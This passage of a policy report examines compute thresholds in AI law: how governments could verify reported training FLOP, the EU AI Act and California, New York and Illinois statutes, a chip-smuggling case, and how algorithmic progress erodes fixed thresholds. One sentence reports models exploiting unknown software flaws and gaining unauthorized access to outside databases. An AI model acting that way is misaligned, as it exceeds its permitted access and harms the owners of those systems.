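Today governments mostly rely on what developers tell them. Ansari reviewed the arrangements in the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom in April 2026 and found no independent technical means of checking whether a reported FLOP figure was correct or whether a developer had disclosed every run. Developers' duties differ considerably from one law to another.

Self-reporting is a reasonable approach when the companies are large and well known. They announce their models because they want to sell them, and many engineers would have to stay silent if a company reported a false compute figure. A more likely problem is honest disagreement about what to count, such as the compute used to generate synthetic data or train a reward model.

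Outside auditors could settle that kind of dispute by comparing the reported figure with training logs, cloud invoices and electricity use, and visiting the data centre if the numbers didn't match. Belfield suggested that auditors of the largest data centres receive continuing, anonymised reports of chip use, and that inspectors later check the machines against those reports. Ansari rates physical inspection as ready to use now, though it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring.

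An ordinary audit still depends on records that the developer supplies. Ansari cites a scheme by Brundage and colleagues that ranks AI audits by how much confidence they give. At the highest of its four levels, auditors could inspect at short notice, test samples of the hardware and monitor it continuously, to catch a company that was actively deceiving them. Brundage and colleagues judged that this level was not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

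Strict verification would give the right answer even if the developer lied. In one design, from Shavit's 2023 monitoring proposal, chips would save snapshots of the model's weights during training, along with a digital fingerprint of each. An inspector could later rerun a short stretch of the training from one snapshot and check whether it leads to the next. This would show that the run happened as the developer described, but nobody yet has a version that is both provably secure and efficient enough for frontier training.

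Another idea is to put a FLOP counter inside each chip. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that record its operations, but Nvidia built them for finding faults, and they are not secure against the chip's owner. Ansari describes a design by the researcher Petrie that would put thousands of tiny security circuits on the chip, each with about 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand of them would use 400 million transistors, or half a percent of the H100's 80 billion, so the chip has room for them. But the circuits would also have to resist tampering by an owner with physical access to the chip, and Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors per circuit are enough for the necessary protections.

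The H100 also has a secure mode that lets an outsider verify what software it is running. According to the sources Ansari reviewed, the mode did not yet work across several chips at once, so it could not be used to check a run on 40,000 chips.

Ansari sorted 20 such mechanisms by readiness:

| Rating | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ready now | Working systems or prototypes exist | Cloud billing records, rough power monitoring, physical inspection, export controls |
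| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Identity checks on cloud customers, a chip registry, location checks by software |
| Needs research | Plausible, but without a working prototype | FLOP counters on chips, proof of training, built-in off-switches |
| Speculative | A concept with no clear way to build it | Runs that start only when several governments approve them cryptographically |

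The ratings are one author's reading of published work, so secret projects may be further along, but the general pattern is still convincing. Most of what a national regulator needs for a reporting duty is in the first two rows, while rival governments checking each other would need much of the third. Ansari cites an estimate that the on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough of the world's chips to have them.

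### Smuggled chips

On 8 December 2026 the US Justice Department charged a Chinese executive with smuggling Nvidia chips into China for Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore (PBS News, *DOJ says Chinese CEO helped Megaspeed smuggle Nvidia chips into China*, 2026). The case concerns servers worth more than $2.5 billion (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Executives Give Conflicting Accounts of Megaspeed Sales Halt*, 2026). No court has yet ruled on the charges.

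AI capital spending was on course to approach $1 trillion in 2026, so $2.5 billion is a tiny share of the market. But at an illustrative price of $40,000 for a chip and its share of a server, it would buy about 62,000 chips, which is around the middle of the range for a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP. Belfield's earlier judgement that diversion was "relatively small and insignificant" could be correct as a percentage even if enough chips were diverted for a frontier run.

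The case also shows how slowly the authorities can learn about a diversion. US Commerce Department investigators began examining Megaspeed in 2024, about two years before the charges, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). Nvidia halted sales to the company in October 2025. Nvidia's general counsel said he told the chief executive, Jensen Huang, "right away", while Huang said he found out much later. Huang was due to testify to the Senate Banking Committee two days after the charges, according to Shalev's *FBI Charges a Multibillion-Dollar Plot to Ship Nvidia Chips to China* (2026). If the chip maker is to be the first to notice an unusual buyer, it matters how quickly the warning reaches the company's leaders and then the government.

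The Justice Department alleges that Megaspeed offers cloud services but also helps divert controlled chips to China. Under the cloud proposal, a government would rely on companies like Megaspeed for its records, as well as on Microsoft and Amazon.

Location checks would help with newer chips. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves the chip is nearby. Researchers whom Ansari cites think a few dozen servers could cover the world for less than $1 million over several years. This is one of the cheapest proposals in the field, and it would show where a chip is without revealing anything about the owner's work.

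### Training spread over many sites

Most of these methods also assume that a run takes place in one large data centre. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, a 2024 essay, argued that training would spread across multiple sites because nearly everyone in AI would benefit. A large company could use five two-gigawatt sites instead of finding ten gigawatts in one place. Universities with a few hundred chips each could pool them, and Chinese developers could make better use of a limited supply. Providers that watched only for customers above a threshold at their own facility might then miss a run split across several facilities.

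The essay acknowledged the technical difficulty of training across several sites. Chips constantly exchange updates to billions of parameters during training, and distance slows the exchange. Developers have since learned to train with much less communication. Ansari cites research that cut the necessary bandwidth about a hundredfold, and reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections.

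That is still far from the frontier. By the 6ND formula, a model with 10 billion parameters would need about 170 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP, more than ten times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. Training runs spread over small, scattered sites are a gap in coverage that may grow, but there is little sign so far that anyone has trained a frontier model this way.

A run that a large company spreads over its own data centres may well reach the frontier, but each site is large enough to find, and the company has the same duty to report the total compute. For now, distributed training mainly weakens methods that look for a single big cluster, and has much less effect on a law that requires a known company to report how much compute it used.

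### When the rule is a ban

A regulator enforcing a reporting duty can tolerate missing some runs. It loses the chance to examine those models early, but will probably hear about them when the companies release them. Under a ban, the developers that matter most are those with a reason to hide their runs, and a single missed run could defeat the ban's purpose. Governments would also want proof that their rivals were obeying the ban.

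Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026) describes what such a ban would require, building on a draft international agreement by Scher and colleagues (2025). States would prohibit training above a compute threshold. To enforce this, they would move every cluster of AI chips above a certain size into monitored data centres and track chip production so that new chips went only there. Equipment in those centres would have to distinguish prohibited training from permitted work, such as answering users' questions with existing models or training small ones. It would also have to withstand tampering by the state that owned it. Each government would have to let others check its compliance.

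Ansari's table lists much of that equipment under "needs research." If governments didn't trust it, Barnett's last resort would be to switch the chips off and let foreign inspectors confirm that the chips had no power. That would work, but it would stop people from running existing models on those chips and make the ban far more expensive.

Timing also matters more under a ban. A late report can still lead to a useful safety test, but a government that discovers a dangerous run after it has finished is left trying to monitor how people use the model, on far smaller groups of chips. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a handful can run it afterwards, and the weights of the largest open models fit in about one terabyte. Barnett notes that nobody knows how to prove that a developer has deleted every copy.

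Better training methods would steadily weaken the ban. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take 10^25 in about two years at the slowest of these rates, or in seven months at the fastest. Barnett therefore thinks that any halt lasting more than a few months would need limits on AI research as well as on training.

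Research is much harder to observe than a large run. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis which found that researchers developed about half of the improved methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with fewer than eight H100-equivalents, or around 10^21 FLOP. That is a hundred-thousandth of 10^26 FLOP, and Scher calls computing at this scale effectively undetectable. Improvements that help only in large runs would be easier to detect, because testing them takes more chips, but the small experiments that come first would still be hidden.

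Scher lists 28 ways to make up for this, including rewards for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers, software that monitors employees' computers, international search warrants and lie detectors, which Scher admits have not been shown to be reliable for screening. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people do work that matters at the frontier, few enough to make such checks conceivable. If AI systems take over the research, having so few people to check will help much less.

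Intrusive inspection has precedents. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted it at nuclear sites despite deep mistrust, and American nuclear plants have had resident government inspectors since 1978. Barnett thinks world leaders would refuse similar checks on AI today, but might accept them if they came to fear a catastrophe. For now, Barnett recommends steps that would keep such checks possible, such as tracking chips, funding research on monitoring and requiring developers to report new abilities.

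Several of these steps would make a reporting duty more reliable too. But Barnett also suggests limiting direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and steering them towards cloud services. This and the limits on research would affect universities and small companies that never come near the threshold. A reporting duty need not affect them, but an enforceable ban would have to restrict what they buy and study to control what the largest companies train.

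## Where have lawmakers drawn the line?

Lawmakers who use compute thresholds have mostly chosen one of two numbers. The EU's AI Act uses 10^25 FLOP, while laws in California, New York and Illinois use 10^26. A model trained with as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B, about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, therefore exceeds the EU threshold but not the one used by the three states.

The Center for Data Innovation argues in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) that these definitions have no strong technical basis. President Biden's administration introduced the 10^26 threshold in a 2023 executive order, when no model on the market had crossed it, and the states kept it.

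Some laws add a test of cost or revenue to the compute threshold. The duties also vary, from publishing a short report to getting permission before release.

| Rule | Compute threshold | Other conditions | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | Developer can contest the presumption; Commission can add smaller models | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents, secure the weights | In force; Commission can enforce it since August 2026 |
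| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Separate threshold for computing clusters | Report training plans, security measures and test results to the government | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | More than 10^26 operations | Training compute worth more than $100 million | Safety plan, shutdown capability, yearly audits, incident reports within 72 hours | Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
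| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Stricter duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | Transparency report, incident reports within 15 days; large developers also publish and follow a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | Same revenue test; exempts academic research at the state's universities | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours and a filing every two years | Takes effect in January 2027 |
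| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | More than 10^26 operations | Same revenue test | Similar to New York, plus a yearly independent audit | Takes effect in January 2027; audits start in 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act | More than 10^26 operations in the July 2026 bill | Duties rise with the developer's size | Evaluations; government could block dangerous models | Proposal, since revised |
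| MONITOR Act | "Advanced" AI models | – | Government approval before release | Proposal |
| SAFE AI Act | "Frontier" models | – | Safety frameworks, incident reports, outside checks | Discussion draft |

The American laws count "integer or floating-point operations", so a developer can't avoid them by training with integer arithmetic.

### From an executive order to three state laws

Under Executive Order 14110, companies had to tell the federal government about planned and current training runs above the threshold, how they protected the weights, and how their models performed in safety tests. The order also required reports on computing clusters able to perform 10^20 operations per second, which at full speed would reach 10^26 operations in about 12 days. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office. A month later xAI released Grok 3, which the Center for Data Innovation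 identifies as the first model to pass 10^26 FLOP.

The states didn't copy the order's lower threshold for biological models. Their laws cover only foundation models, which they define as models trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A specialised protein model is outside these laws however much compute is used to train it.

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Newsom vetoed it, partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He warned that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed SB 53. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as the stricter of the two. According to a summary on LexBlog, SB 53 dropped the shutdown requirement,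 the rigid testing and audits, and the 72-hour deadline for incident reports. Newsom's objection also applies to SB 53, which uses the same compute threshold and places no requirements on smaller models.

California's SB 53, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has two tiers. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model using more than 10^26 operations. When a frontier developer releases such a model, it must publish a short report giving the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any restrictions. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

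The second tier covers any "large frontier developer", meaning one that, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. It must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, through weapons assistance, autonomous crime or loss of control. The developer must also summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model, and it normally reports to the state every three months on risks from using its models internally.

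Because of the revenue test, a start-up that had raised billions of dollars but had no revenue could train one of the world's largest models and owe only the basic duties. It would also face no civil penalty under SB 53 for ignoring those duties, because the penalties apply only to large frontier developers. Even for a large developer, the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is less than 1 percent of Denain and Wu's lowest cost estimate for a training run of 10^26 FLOP.

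New York's legislature passed a bill in 2025 with cost tests and a special rule for distilled models, then replaced its definitions in March 2026 with California's, almost word for word. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first offence and $3 million for each later one. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* still goes further than California's law in some ways. A large frontier developer can't develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the regulator's costs.

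Illinois added the first mandatory audits, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the start date as January 2028. The Senate-passed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars auditors from having a financial interest in the company and gives them access to unredacted documents. Auditors check whether the company has met the law's requirements, including following its own framework, but don't rule on whether a model is safe. Only companies in the upper tier have to hire an auditor, so the audits won't find a developer that has wrongly concluded it is exempt.

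CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state and foreign rules up to June 2026, finds that the most demanding state bills failed while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. That helps explain why three states passed such similar laws. The largest developers were already publishing safety frameworks, as the California legislature noted in its act.

### Europe's presumption

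Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. According to the Center for Data Innovation, the developer can then contest the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced models. If the Commission disagrees, the developer has to carry out the full set of tests and precautions.

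The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP if its capabilities or impact match those of models above the line. The Act lists other evidence the Commission can use, such as benchmark results and the number of users.

This is close to the first filter that Koessler and colleagues recommended. A developer can ask the Commission to remove a model that was wrongly included, and the Commission can add one that was wrongly exempted. SB 53 allows neither correction, so until the legislature changes the definition, it covers a mediocre model that took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train but not an excellent one that took 9 × 10^25.

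California's rule is easier to apply, since a developer needs only one calculation to find out whether it is covered. A European developer just below the threshold has to consider whether the Commission might designate its model anyway. But few companies are near 10^25 FLOP, and those that are can afford legal advice, so the Commission's power to correct mistakes seems worth some uncertainty.

### Proposals in Washington

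Members of Congress have put forward three serious proposals on frontier AI, none of which is law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

The FRONTIER Act has the most specific published definition. Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, reports that the bill introduced in July covered models above 10^26 operations and let officials adjust that threshold by rule. Only the very largest developers had to hire licensed independent verifiers, the bill's heaviest duty. In a summary reported in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the sponsors presented uniform national standards as a way to avoid a patchwork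 of state rules. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, and Hashim and colleagues call her version the least prescriptive of the three proposals.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence for each advanced model before release, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The definition of an advanced model matters most in a licensing bill, because a developer just above the line could have to delay or cancel a product, whereas SB 53 requires such a developer to publish some documents.

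The SAFE AI Act is still a draft. Its sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), refers to "frontier labs" and "frontier models" without giving a numerical threshold. According to the announcement, the Act would include civil penalties, emergency authority to stop a model that poses an immediate danger, and rules that adapt as the technology changes.

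The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary and applies only to the companies that signed it, so it doesn't need a FLOP threshold to determine who is covered. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. A new developer isn't covered until it signs.

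### Which operations count

SB 53 counts the computing used for "the original training run" and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. New York and Illinois use the same wording. All three states therefore count post-training, which Heim and Koessler advised against in 2024.

The state laws don't mention the compute a developer uses to generate synthetic data, run reward models or train a teacher model. The EU's AI Act is clearer about synthetic data. Recital 111, in the explanatory text before the rules, lists generating it as part of training computation, along with pretraining and fine-tuning.

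Suppose a company makes a model as follows:

- it runs an older model to write training data, using 2 × 10^25 FLOP
- it pretrains the new model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP
- it uses another 3 × 10^25 FLOP for reinforcement learning.

If the company counts only pretraining and reinforcement learning, the total is 9 × 10^25 FLOP, just below the American threshold. Counting the synthetic data as well raises the total to 1.1 × 10^26, which is above the threshold. Under SB 53, which total applies depends on whether writing the data was part of "the original training run". The company could reasonably argue that it wasn't, because the older model did that work before training began. A regulator could reasonably reply that the company produced the data specifically for this run.

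Both totals are far above Europe's 10^25 FLOP threshold, so which one is used wouldn't matter for this model. It would matter for one a tenth of the size, and the recital supports using the higher total.

A company close to the threshold could also put more compute into data and less into pretraining. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports a broader worry that firms will stay just below 10^26 FLOP, or arrange their business to avoid $500 million in revenue. The incentive is probably weak for now. A developer can meet SB 53's reporting duty with the system card it would normally publish anyway, so it has little reason to redesign a run costing over $100 million. A licensing law would give developers a much stronger incentive to avoid the threshold.

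New York's original bill covered any model made by distilling a frontier model if the distillation used more than $5 million of compute, according to the National Law Review. At Denain and Wu's prices, a student model that took 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train would have cost between $6 million and $28 million, so it would have qualified even though it used only a twentieth of the compute in the main threshold. But the duties fell only on developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models, so the bill would have covered a leading company's small distilled models but not a copy made by a start-up. The law as amended in 2026 treats distilled models like any other.

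Duties are also unclear when one company modifies another's model. Suppose one company openly releases a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and another uses 2 × 10^24 FLOP to remove its safeguards. The modified copy probably still meets SB 53's definition of a frontier model, because the count includes the original run. But the second company is probably not a frontier developer, because California's definition depends on the compute that "the person has used, or intends to use", and this company used a fiftieth of the threshold. The original developer has duties for the model it released, but SB 53 doesn't clearly require anyone to report on the altered copy. The Illinois Senate's version omits the reference to compute the person used, so a regulator could argue slightly more easily that the second company is covered.

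SB 1047 would have kept the original developer responsible for cheaply modified copies of its model. Another company would have taken over that responsibility only if it fine-tuned the model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. Critics could fairly ask how a developer could control weights that anyone can download. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, as a rule of thumb, a company that modifies a model takes on a developer's duties if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Fine-tuning usually takes so little compute that most modifications are well below either limit.

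### A leading model below 10^26 FLOP

Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, so how the law treats such models matters in practice. Under SB 53, their treatment depends on what else the developer has trained.

California's law doesn't apply to a company that has never begun a training run above the threshold, even if the company has $50 billion in revenue and the best model in the world. The state would not require it to produce a framework, transparency report or incident report.

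The act defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. A company that has trained at least one is a frontier developer, but nearly all its duties concern only its frontier models. Its framework has to cover only those models, and it has to publish a transparency report only when it releases one. The act encourages it to report serious incidents involving smaller models but doesn't require this. Even the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk covers only risk from frontier models.

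This can produce strange results when a large frontier developer trains a very large model for internal use and distils it into a smaller one for sale. The developer would have to send the state summaries of the risks from using the large model internally, but would have no duty to publish a risk assessment for the smaller one, even if millions of people used it.

SB 53's whistleblower rules are broader because they use a separate definition of catastrophic risk, which refers to foundation models of any size. The law therefore protects an employee responsible for safety at a frontier developer who reports a serious danger from a smaller model, but only if the company has or is training at least one model above the threshold.

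The legislature partly anticipated the problem. One of its findings in SB 53 is that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might pose catastrophic risks in future and require new legislation. It didn't mention that a leading company might produce a frontier model with less than 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic and its main rivals publish safety information for their important models anyway. For models below that threshold, though, this is voluntary, and a company could stop without breaking SB 53. Much of the law's purpose was to make such practices mandatory.

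### The record so far

The most detailed assessment of SB 53 is *Trust but Verify*, by Ziosi (2026) and twelve co-authors, which the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published in November. They describe the law as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving government the means to check them. In the year after it passed, hypothetical risks became documented ones when, for example, models found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. They consider the law a critical first step, but think California needs more capacity to evaluate models and must make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. They also say that which companies the law should cover is one of the choices the state has to make as it implements the law.

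They know both sides well. One has since joined the California office that receives the incident reports, and another joined Anthropic.

John Bailey compares the three state laws in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) and judges them favourably. He argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* also approves of SB 53's limited scope, but says the definition of a frontier model could be better. These judgements are mainly about the laws' design. Only California's was in force in 2026, so there has been little chance to compare results.

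Outsiders can't yet see much of what has happened under it either. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to start publishing anonymised yearly summaries until January 2027. New York's summaries start in 2028.

There seems to have been no public dispute in California over whether a particular model was covered. This is weak evidence that the definition works, because SB 53 doesn't require developers to publish their FLOP totals. A company can privately calculate that a model is below the threshold and release it without explaining that decision. The public learned that some Claude models were below the threshold only because Anthropic chose to disclose it.

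A little more information will be public from 2027, when New York's regulator has to publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed statements. The list will name companies, not models, and it won't include a company that hasn't filed because it thinks it is exempt.

The European Commission gained the power to enforce its rules for general-purpose models in August 2026. It can demand documents, test models itself and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The four months since then are very little time for a company to contest a classification, receive a decision and challenge it in court. But the AI Act requires the Commission to publish and update a list of the models it classifies as posing systemic risk, so outsiders should be able to see which models are listed and question the omissions.

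## How quickly does a fixed threshold go out of date?

When the EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, the largest known training run was for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Epoch AI estimates that it used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, five times the Act's threshold. By December 2026, the largest known run was for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released that September. It used about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, 94 times the threshold, according to Our World in Data, which charts Epoch AI's figures.

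As companies spend more on training, more models cross a fixed threshold, and a rule written for a few exceptional models starts to cover ordinary ones. Meanwhile, algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed to train a dangerous model, so some dangerous models fall below the threshold. Raising the threshold would make the rule selective again but exempt more dangerous models, while lowering it would cover those models and many harmless ones too.

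### More models above the threshold

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models would exceed the thresholds then in use. They projected the total compute that developers would spend on training each year, then divided it among models of different sizes in roughly the proportions of earlier years. Counting the models above each threshold gave the forecast. These are their 90 percent confidence intervals for the running total:

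| By the end of | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Models above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 51 to 119 | 12 to 38 |
| 2028 | 103 to 306 | 45 to 148 |

In the forecast, each year adds more models than the year before. The range for the number of models above 10^26 FLOP in 2028 is close to the range for those above 10^25 FLOP in 2026, so making the threshold ten times higher delays the growth in the number of models it covers by only about two years.

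Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reached a similar result with a different method. It projected the size of the largest training run from investment, chip prices and the length of runs, then assumed that other models would be spread out below it much as they had been since 2010. Its median forecast was about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. In its most cautious scenario, where investment levels off once companies have finished the clusters already under construction, the 2030 figure is still 61.

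In mid-2025, Epoch AI counted 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, the latest count to compare with these forecasts. The first, GPT-4, came out in March 2023. If developers kept up the average pace between those dates, the total would reach about 55 by the end of 2026, near the bottom of Kumar and Manning's range. The pace has probably risen since mid-2025, so their forecast for 10^25 looks reasonable.

Their forecast for 10^26 FLOP is harder to check, and it may be too high. Epoch AI put xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. The estimate for GPT-6 Astra, 19 months later, is only twice that. Epoch AI's median forecast assumed that the largest run would grow about elevenfold over that period, or 4.6-fold a year. Grok-3 was unusually large for its time, which makes the growth since then look slower. Companies may also have done larger runs that outsiders don't know about. Our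 World in Data notes that about half of notable models have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading ones. On the other hand, Kaplan wrote that public estimates for Claude models had typically been too high.

The number of models also overstates how many companies a rule affects. The 33 models in the 2025 count came from 12 developers, and a developer with four large models needs only one safety framework. The regulator's workload depends more on how the law counts models. Epoch AI treats DeepSeek-V3 and R1 as one model because DeepSeek built R1 from V3, but a law that counted every version separately would cover many more models. Epoch AI's forecast also includes only notable models. It knew of at least 324 models that probably took more than 10^23 FLOP to train, but counted only 156 as notable. As a threshold falls further behind the frontier, such forecasts will miss more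 of the models above it.

### Less compute for the same ability

Suppose the compute needed for some ability falls by a factor g each year. If it takes C₀ FLOP today, then after t years it takes

C = C₀ / g^t

and the time for a tenfold fall is ln 10 / ln g. Barnett cites estimates of g from 3 to 60. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the 2025 paper by Ho, Denain and colleagues, is nearer the bottom of that range at about 6. They placed models and benchmarks on a single scale of ability, then worked out how much less compute later models took to reach the same point. For an ability that needs 10^26 FLOP today, the three rates give:

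| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time until 10^25 FLOP is enough | Compute needed after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP |

The estimates in the last column differ by a factor of 400. A legislature that wanted its threshold to fall automatically as methods improve would first have to decide which estimate to believe.

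Estimates of progress differ partly because some researchers measure how well a model predicts text, while others measure how well it does on benchmarks. Reasoning training raises benchmark scores without improving text prediction, so estimates based on benchmarks tend to show faster progress.

The estimate also depends on which models are compared. DeepSeek-V3 matched Llama 3.1 405B five months later with less than a tenth of the training compute. If that pace continued for a year, the gain would be more than 300-fold, which is not credible as a general rate. Any estimate based on the model that matches an old score with the least compute will pick out cases like this. A regulator worried about the first dangerous model below the threshold may still want that estimate, because one such model is enough to cause harm.

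The measured efficiency gain from new methods also depends on the size of the run used to test them. Davidson gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the newer model, so the 2026 methods seem about 3.3 times as efficient. But if the company tests the 2026 methods in a run of 10^25 FLOP, the 2025 methods could match the result with 2.5 × 10^25, so the same methods seem only 2.5 times as efficient at that size.

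### Who benefits from better methods

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) found a much larger gap of this kind in the historical record. Earlier research had estimated that better methods made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues removed important innovations from small models to measure how much each contributed. Together, those innovations accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and others described in the literature accounted for less than another tenfold.

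Most of the missing progress came from the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which replaced an older design, the LSTM. The transformer's advantage grows with compute, so it hardly showed in small experiments. When Gundlach and colleagues accounted for this, they could explain a 6,930-fold gain for frontier-sized runs.

For small runs, progress was less than 100-fold in eleven years, or at most about 1.5-fold a year. At that rate, the compute requirement takes at least five and a half years to fall tenfold. Patel and Han's small-scale experiments, which included better training data, suggest a slightly higher rate of about 1.9-fold a year, if their gains from data and from model recipes multiply. Both rates are well below the lowest that Barnett cites.

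The most alarming version of the argument against thresholds is that progress could continue until one consumer chip can train a catastrophically dangerous model. Barnett points out that governing AI through compute would then probably become infeasible. An A100, a data-centre chip, performs about 10^22 FLOP in a year at full speed. Reducing the compute needed from 10^26 to 10^22 FLOP would take 8.4 years if it fell threefold a year, 5.1 years at sixfold and just over two years at 60-fold. But those rates mostly apply to models much larger than one chip could train. Someone with a single chip could use only the methods that also work at 10^22 FLOP, and the evidence suggests that these improve far more slowly.

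Scale-dependent methods hold back a well-funded start-up much less than they hold back students and hobbyists. If the gain from the technique in Davidson's other invented example rises steadily from 1.1-fold at 10^20 FLOP to fourfold at 10^25, and keeps rising at that rate, it is about threefold at 10^24 and fivefold at 10^26. A company training at 10^24 FLOP would get more than half the benefit that the largest developers do. Such methods are a good reason to think that students and hobbyists will stay behind for years, but not that every company below 10^26 FLOP will. They also do little to hold back a developer that starts from someone else's open weights or distils a stronger model.

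### Raising or lowering the number

Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a run of 10^26 FLOP, the largest of its day. Our World in Data reports that the compute used for notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. If the largest run grows at that rate, it uses 4.3 × 10^26 FLOP a year later. By then, even at the slowest rate of algorithmic progress, a run of 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP can produce the ability. After two years, the largest run uses 1.8 × 10^27 FLOP, more than 160 times the 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP then needed to produce the ability.

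A regulator who wants to follow the frontier has to keep raising the threshold, while one who wants to catch every model with a given ability has to keep lowering it. Erben and colleagues preferred to follow the frontier. Catching every model with the ability gets harder each year, because smaller training runs begin to produce such models while the number of large runs also grows.

Heim and Koessler thought it was not obvious which way a threshold should move. Better training methods are a reason to lower it. But if tests show that models just above the threshold pose little risk, the regulator should raise it and concentrate on models that might pose more. Cheaper computing and better methods also bring developers with fewer resources under the rules. The rules are a greater burden for these developers, and oversight becomes more expensive for the government.

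The right threshold also depends on society's defences. An ability may be very dangerous when it first appears but much less so two years later, if software companies have used the time to fix the flaws it can exploit. In that case the government needn't apply the rules to small models that later gain the ability. If defences haven't improved, raising the threshold would exempt models as dangerous as the ones the government was worried about two years earlier.

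At the end of 2026, the more pressing problem with the 10^26 FLOP threshold in American state laws is the models that fall below it, as Anthropic's disclosure about its Claude models showed. As backslashN points out, Anthropic's figures include reinforcement learning, so they aren't below 10^26 just because they leave out post-training.

On 7 December 2026 California legislators introduced AB 1, which would lower the threshold in SB 53 to 10^25 FLOP. Mowshowitz (2026) reads the bill in detail in *RTFB* and strongly endorses it, subject to technical fixes. Kumar and Manning forecast that at the end of 2026 a threshold of 10^25 will cover three to four times as many models as one of 10^26. That increase seems manageable, especially since most of SB 53's duties fall only on companies with revenue above $500 million.

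### Review by the legislature

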